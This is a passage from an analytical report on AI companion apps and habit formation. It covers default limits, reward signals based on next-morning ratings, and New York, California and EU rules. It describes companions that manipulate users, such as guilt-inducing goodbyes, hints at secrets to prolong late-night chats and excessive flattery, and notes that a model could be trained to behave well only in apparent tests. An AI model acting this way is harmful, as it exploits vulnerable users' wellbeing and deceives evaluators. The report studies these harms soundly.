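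Allcott and colleagues also suggest requiring companies to prompt users to set limits, or to start everyone with a default limit that they can change. A default reaches people who would never look for a limit because they don't think they need one, and users who are content with their use can change it in a few taps. Allcott and colleagues expect voluntary limits to help teenagers less, since many teenagers have no settled view of how much use is good for them.

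### Forecasts and warnings

An app could correct Petra's naivete by asking her on the first of the month how long she expects to talk, then showing her that forecast next to her actual total at month's end. In the earlier worked example, naivete affected whether she would accept a limit but not how long she talked. If that is right, the comparison will do little good unless the same screen offers her a limit.

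Warnings that a companion may be habit-forming are less promising. Participants in the social media experiment predicted their own habits well but hardly acted on those predictions, so ignorance wasn't their main problem. Allcott and colleagues cite a forthcoming experiment in which digital wellness courses reduced college students' self-reported signs of addiction. But students who have just taken such a course may know which answers look good, so usage logs would be better evidence.

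An app can easily turn a usage report into an advertisement. It could congratulate Petra on 300 evenings together, or compare her with users who talk for four hours a day so that her ninety minutes look modest.

### Weakening the habit without spoiling the talks

Designers can also make a companion less relationship-seeking, so that each evening of use does less to strengthen the urge to return. This change has the best direct evidence, because Kirk and colleagues randomly varied an AI's warmth and found that people became less attached to the colder versions. But people also found those versions less engaging, and using a companion less can leave a user better or worse off.

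In the worked example, Petra settles at 90 minutes a day when each unit of habit stock adds 0.4 to the pull of another hour. If a redesign cuts that figure to 0.3, she settles at about 77 minutes. The table gives her daily utility in pence, leaving out any lasting effect of past use (φ = 0).

| What the habit stock does | Before, at 90 minutes | After, at 77 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Makes the talks more valuable | 67.5 | 44 |
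| Only adds temptation | −22.5 | −5.5 |

The redesign in the first row made a good thing duller, while the one in the second removed part of an urge that gave her nothing. A regulator who counted minutes would rate both redesigns the same. The safest features to remove are therefore those that increase use without making the conversations better, such as pleas to stay when she says goodbye and messages about having missed her.

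A companion could also encourage its users to see other people. Linthicum reports wide support at the Stanford workshop for companions that serve as practice for human relationships and don't replace them. Many users say their companion already motivates them to seek company, according to Goutbeek, but people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise. The trials described earlier compared chatbots with human contact, journals and games, but none compared a companion that suggests calling a friend with one that doesn't.

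Such a trial would need to count the phone calls and visits, because a company could satisfy the rule merely by adding a stock sentence, such as "Have you spoken to a friend today?", to the end of a message that also asks Petra to stay.

### Changing what the company earns from

A company that profits from overuse has a reason to weaken every remedy above. Goutbeek would therefore ban advertising on AI products that people use for emotional or therapeutic purposes. To run adverts, a provider would have to show that its product doesn't simulate empathy or respond to therapeutic concerns.

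The main objection is that advertising pays for free access. Goutbeek replies that an AI therapy tool with real medical benefits should go through medical approval, and that people lose little by going without a tool that has no measurable benefit. This reply overlooks benefits that are real but not medical. A lonely man who can't afford a subscription may get some comfort from a free companion, even though no health service will prescribe it.

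Goutbeek's fallback is to ban paid influence inside the chatbot's answers. No major provider sold such placement in April 2026, so a ban would have met little resistance from established businesses. It would protect Petra from mistaking an advert for advice, but the company would still earn more from adverts beside the conversation the longer she talked.

Moving to subscriptions is only a partial remedy, because a subscription company gains from users' attachment even if it gains nothing from extra minutes of use. A promise never to raise an existing customer's price would reduce that gain, since the company could no longer charge Petra £4 a month while the habit forms and £20 afterwards. However, the company could technically keep the promise by starting everyone at a high official price with a temporary discount. Letting users take their conversation history to a rival would also weaken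 the company's hold, because Petra could replace her companion more easily, but it would not make her habit of talking to a companion easier to break.

Independent ratings would put pressure on companies through their reputations. Goutbeek uses Euro NCAP as a model, the programme that has crash-tested European cars since 1997. After the Rover 100 got one star, demand collapsed and the manufacturer withdrew it. Later, the proportion of serious injuries in crashes was 23% lower for five-star cars than for two-star cars, although buyers of safer cars may also drive differently.

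Testers could rate a companion's farewells in an afternoon by using simulated users, as De Freitas and his co-authors did. Habit is much harder to rate because it may take months to form, with a companion that has adapted to one person. A company could also train its model to behave well in conversations that look like tests, so testers would need records from real users who had agreed to share them.

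### Training on the next morning's judgement

Companies could also change what they train their models to achieve. Chai's early reward model learned from whether users answered a message, and one of Meta's signals was whether they answered within ten minutes. Both reward a companion for keeping Petra up. If the company instead asked her about the conversation the next morning, she would answer when she was tired and no longer tempted to keep chatting.

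The company could ask a random sample of users in the morning whether they talked to the companion for longer than they meant to the night before, and whether they would choose the same evening again. The questions should come from a plain form rather than the companion, which might otherwise learn to coax users into favorable answers.

Suppose a companion can answer a user's goodnight by saying goodnight back or by hinting that it has a secret. Users reply to the hint 60% of the time and to the plain goodnight 10% of the time, but the next morning only 40% of those who got the hint say they would choose the same evening again, compared with 70% of those who got the plain goodnight. A model trained on the morning ratings instead of on replies would learn to say goodnight rather than hint.

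A single morning rating covers an evening of perhaps a hundred replies, so it doesn't show which of them kept the user up. Engineers could train a reward model to predict the morning rating from the whole conversation. A simpler method is to randomly assign users to one of two versions of the companion and keep the version with the better morning ratings. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation would require about 1,600 users in each group. A difference of a fiftieth would require about 40,000 in each, which a large company could still manage.

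Some harms take longer than a night to appear, so the company would also have to ask Petra later. It could show her a summary of her month beside the plan she made at the start, which would make her judgement more reflective.

| When the company asks | What it can detect | What it may miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At once | Whether she enjoyed the reply | Tiredness and regret |
| The next morning | Temptation | A habit that builds slowly |
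| After a month, beside her original plan | Naivete and broken plans | Wants that the product has already changed |
| After several months of lower use | Some wants that the product created | People who refuse to cut down |

Waiting longer gives Petra's regret time to appear, but it isn't always better, because the product also has more time to change what she wants. In the earlier example based on Carroll and colleagues' work, a company that judged its guilt-inducing messages by Petra's January tastes would learn to stop sending them, but if it waited and used her December tastes, it would learn to send more.

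Asking users late also leaves out those who have quit. Suppose 100 people start using a companion, 30 regret it and leave, and 80% of the remaining 70 approve of it after a year. The company would report 80% approval, but only 56 of the original 100 approve.

A company could reduce both problems by using late judgements only to reject designs. It would train on the morning ratings, then drop any version that users regretted after a month or after a period of lower use. Since the company would never reward the model for late approval, training would not push the model to produce it. But the company would also give no credit for slow improvements that users come to appreciate, like those from a good running coach.

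The closest evidence is Chai's own trial, which showed that the choice of signal changes the product, but all its signals came from behaviour during the conversation. A company could also collect ratings from users in the morning and announce that it uses them, but give them only 1% of the weight in training, so an auditor would need to see how much weight each signal gets.

### What New York and California require

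New York's companion law has applied since November 2025, to adults as well as children. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires companies to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. Companies must give this notice at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours if it continues. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) also requires them to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to the law firm Manatt's summary, *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

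These duties may save lives, but they don't address habit. Petra already knows that her companion is software, and she uses it for ninety minutes, so she never sees the three-hour reminder.

California's first companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to have a crisis protocol and to tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might mistake it for one. At least every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

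According to an analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early draft of the law would have required reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Both rules would have covered adults too, but neither is in the enacted law. In *Are We Still Rational Actors?*, Xin, Shen and colleagues (2026) attribute the limited regulation of emotional addiction in the United States partly to bargaining with industry. They argue for "protective friction" because telling users once that they are talking to a chatbot can't protect them from a dependence that builds gradually.

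Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much stricter law for children on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents have sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Most of its duties take effect on 1 July 2027. Several of the rules in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) directly affect habit formation.

| Rule | Who it protects | What it acts on |
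| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice that the user is talking to an AI (both states) | Everyone in New York; in California, minors and anyone who might be misled | Disclosure |
| Suicide and self-harm protocol (both states) | Everyone | Crisis response |
| One hour a session and two hours a day, by default (Adam's Law) | Under-18s | Temptation |
| Push notifications off by default (Adam's Law) | Under-18s | Temptation and habit stock |
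| Memory of earlier conversations off by default (Adam's Law) | Under-18s, with some exceptions from 16 | Habit stock |
| Measures against discouraging breaks, urging frequent return or encouraging emotional reliance (Adam's Law) | Under-18s | Temptation and habit stock |
| Measures against claims of emotion or consciousness, and against excessive flattery (Adam's Law) | Under-18s | Habit stock |

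Only a parent can change the default settings. If no parent has linked an account, they stay as they are.

The evidence is stronger for the rules on emotional claims and reliance, because they target the kind of behaviour that increased attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Memory made little difference in that trial, but the participants were adults who talked to the AI for only a few weeks.

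The time limits would allow a fifteen-year-old to keep Petra's habit. Ninety minutes is under the two-hour daily limit, and the law sets no minimum length for the break between sessions. The daily limit covers all of one company's companions combined, so a child using apps from three companies could talk for six hours a day. Companies must assess the risk of "severe" psychological harm before releasing a new companion, but a habit that makes a teenager lose an hour's sleep may not count as severe.

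Lawmakers also changed how the law treats flattery. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes a June draft that defined "sycophantic" replies partly by whether their main purpose or effect was to increase engagement. The final law covers praise that is excessive for the context. The new wording should be easier to enforce because anyone reading a conversation can judge whether praise is excessive without finding out why the model produced it.

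Independent auditors will check whether companies comply, but the public will not see their reports. The June draft would have let qualified researchers study anonymised audit data. The official digest of the final law describes access only for the attorney general, who can request a report if there is cause and must keep it confidential.

Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that general assistants probably fall under the law, because its definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how the company markets it. They add that a company must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections for children. Adults could therefore get the time limits too, but only from companies that choose not to check ages.

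California may also have no break reminder for minors between January and July 2027. Adam's Law deletes the old three-hour reminder, and the section that deletes it has no delayed start date.

### Europe and the courts

The European Union has no law specifically for companion AI. Its AI Act bans purposefully manipulative techniques that are likely to cause significant harm, but Goutbeek notes that intent is hard to prove when a behaviour emerges from training. The Digital Fairness Act is meant to address addictive design and practices that exploit people's vulnerabilities. In April 2026, Goutbeek expected the European Commission to propose it in the second half of the year. The act cannot protect users until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

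Goutbeek proposes a duty of care for any AI system that people use for emotional support, whatever its maker intended. The duty would ban guilt-inducing replies to users who try to leave and require a plan for what happens to users when a companion service shuts down. Goutbeek also wants to make research easier. Under current EU rules, a clinical study of how chatbots affect psychiatric patients would have to treat the chatbot as a medical device, although the same patients can use it freely at home.

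American courts have moved faster on social media. In March 2026, in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. Allcott and colleagues describe it as the first of thousands of social media addiction cases to reach trial. Meta took in $164.5 billion in 2024, or $6 million about every 19 minutes. But a thousand similar verdicts would cost $6 billion, enough to affect how a company designs its products.

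In a negligence case, courts also consider whether the company could have foreseen the harm and whether it could reasonably have prevented it, which are close to two conditions of the test for exploitation. Lawyers can demand the internal experiments that outsiders otherwise never see. The verdict doesn't settle the law for companions, because they produce their own words, while social media platforms mostly carry other people's. In *Governing AI Companionship*, Wu (2026) draws on experience with social media and expects lawsuits and competition law to help against addictive design, but finds the effect of legislation uncertain.

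The suits against OpenAI that Goutbeek describes concern suicide, not habit. Adam Raine's parents filed the first wrongful death suit against the company in August 2025, and at least seven more suits related to suicide had followed by April 2026. The Raines' complaint alleges that ChatGPT responded with encouragement when their son said he planned to end his life. According to OpenAI, such replies appear only in long conversations, where its safeguards work less well. Limits on long sessions might therefore also make a chatbot safer. But even if the Raines win, a judgment on those grounds might not stop a companion from keeping Petra up until half past twelve.

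### What protection costs

A company can avoid most of Adam's Law by excluding children. Character.AI had already chosen to do so in October 2025, when it announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it would limit their daily chat time, starting at two hours and then reducing it.

Posts that Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues collected show that its teenage users had already reacted strongly to much milder changes, such as new content filters. A ban probably brings both relief and grief, but posts can't show which is more common.

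How quickly a company withdraws a companion affects how much the withdrawal hurts users. In the earlier example of a harmful habit, Petra's utility fell to −75 pence a day in the first month after she stopped. If she instead halved her daily use each month, from 90 minutes to 45 and then to about 22, her utility in the worst month would be −24 pence a day. Judging by these figures, which are invented and assume a habit stock that halves each month, a taper of a few weeks may be too short for a habit that took a year to build.

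A ban also takes something good from teenagers who used the app to write stories or rehearse difficult conversations, and they get nothing in return. Others will move to an app with fewer safeguards. Suppose that, on average, teenagers who stop gain one point of well-being and those who move lose two. The ban then does more harm than good if more than a third of the teenagers move. Allcott and colleagues raise the same worry about bans on social media, and they think it unclear whether no use is better than unregulated use.

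Strict rules can also drive out the more careful companies. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported Adam's Law. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, a startup group objected that the costs would fall disproportionately on small firms. An audit costs about the same whether an app has ten thousand users or ten million, and a small developer abroad may ignore the law.

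Some protections for adults burden users who have no problem much more than others do. A widower who talks to his companion every morning would lose nothing if it always let him leave with a plain goodbye. He would need a few taps to override a default limit, and a fixed daily cap could cut him off on the anniversary of his wife's death. The plain goodbye is the least burdensome of these protections, but neither New York's companion law nor California's requires it for adults.
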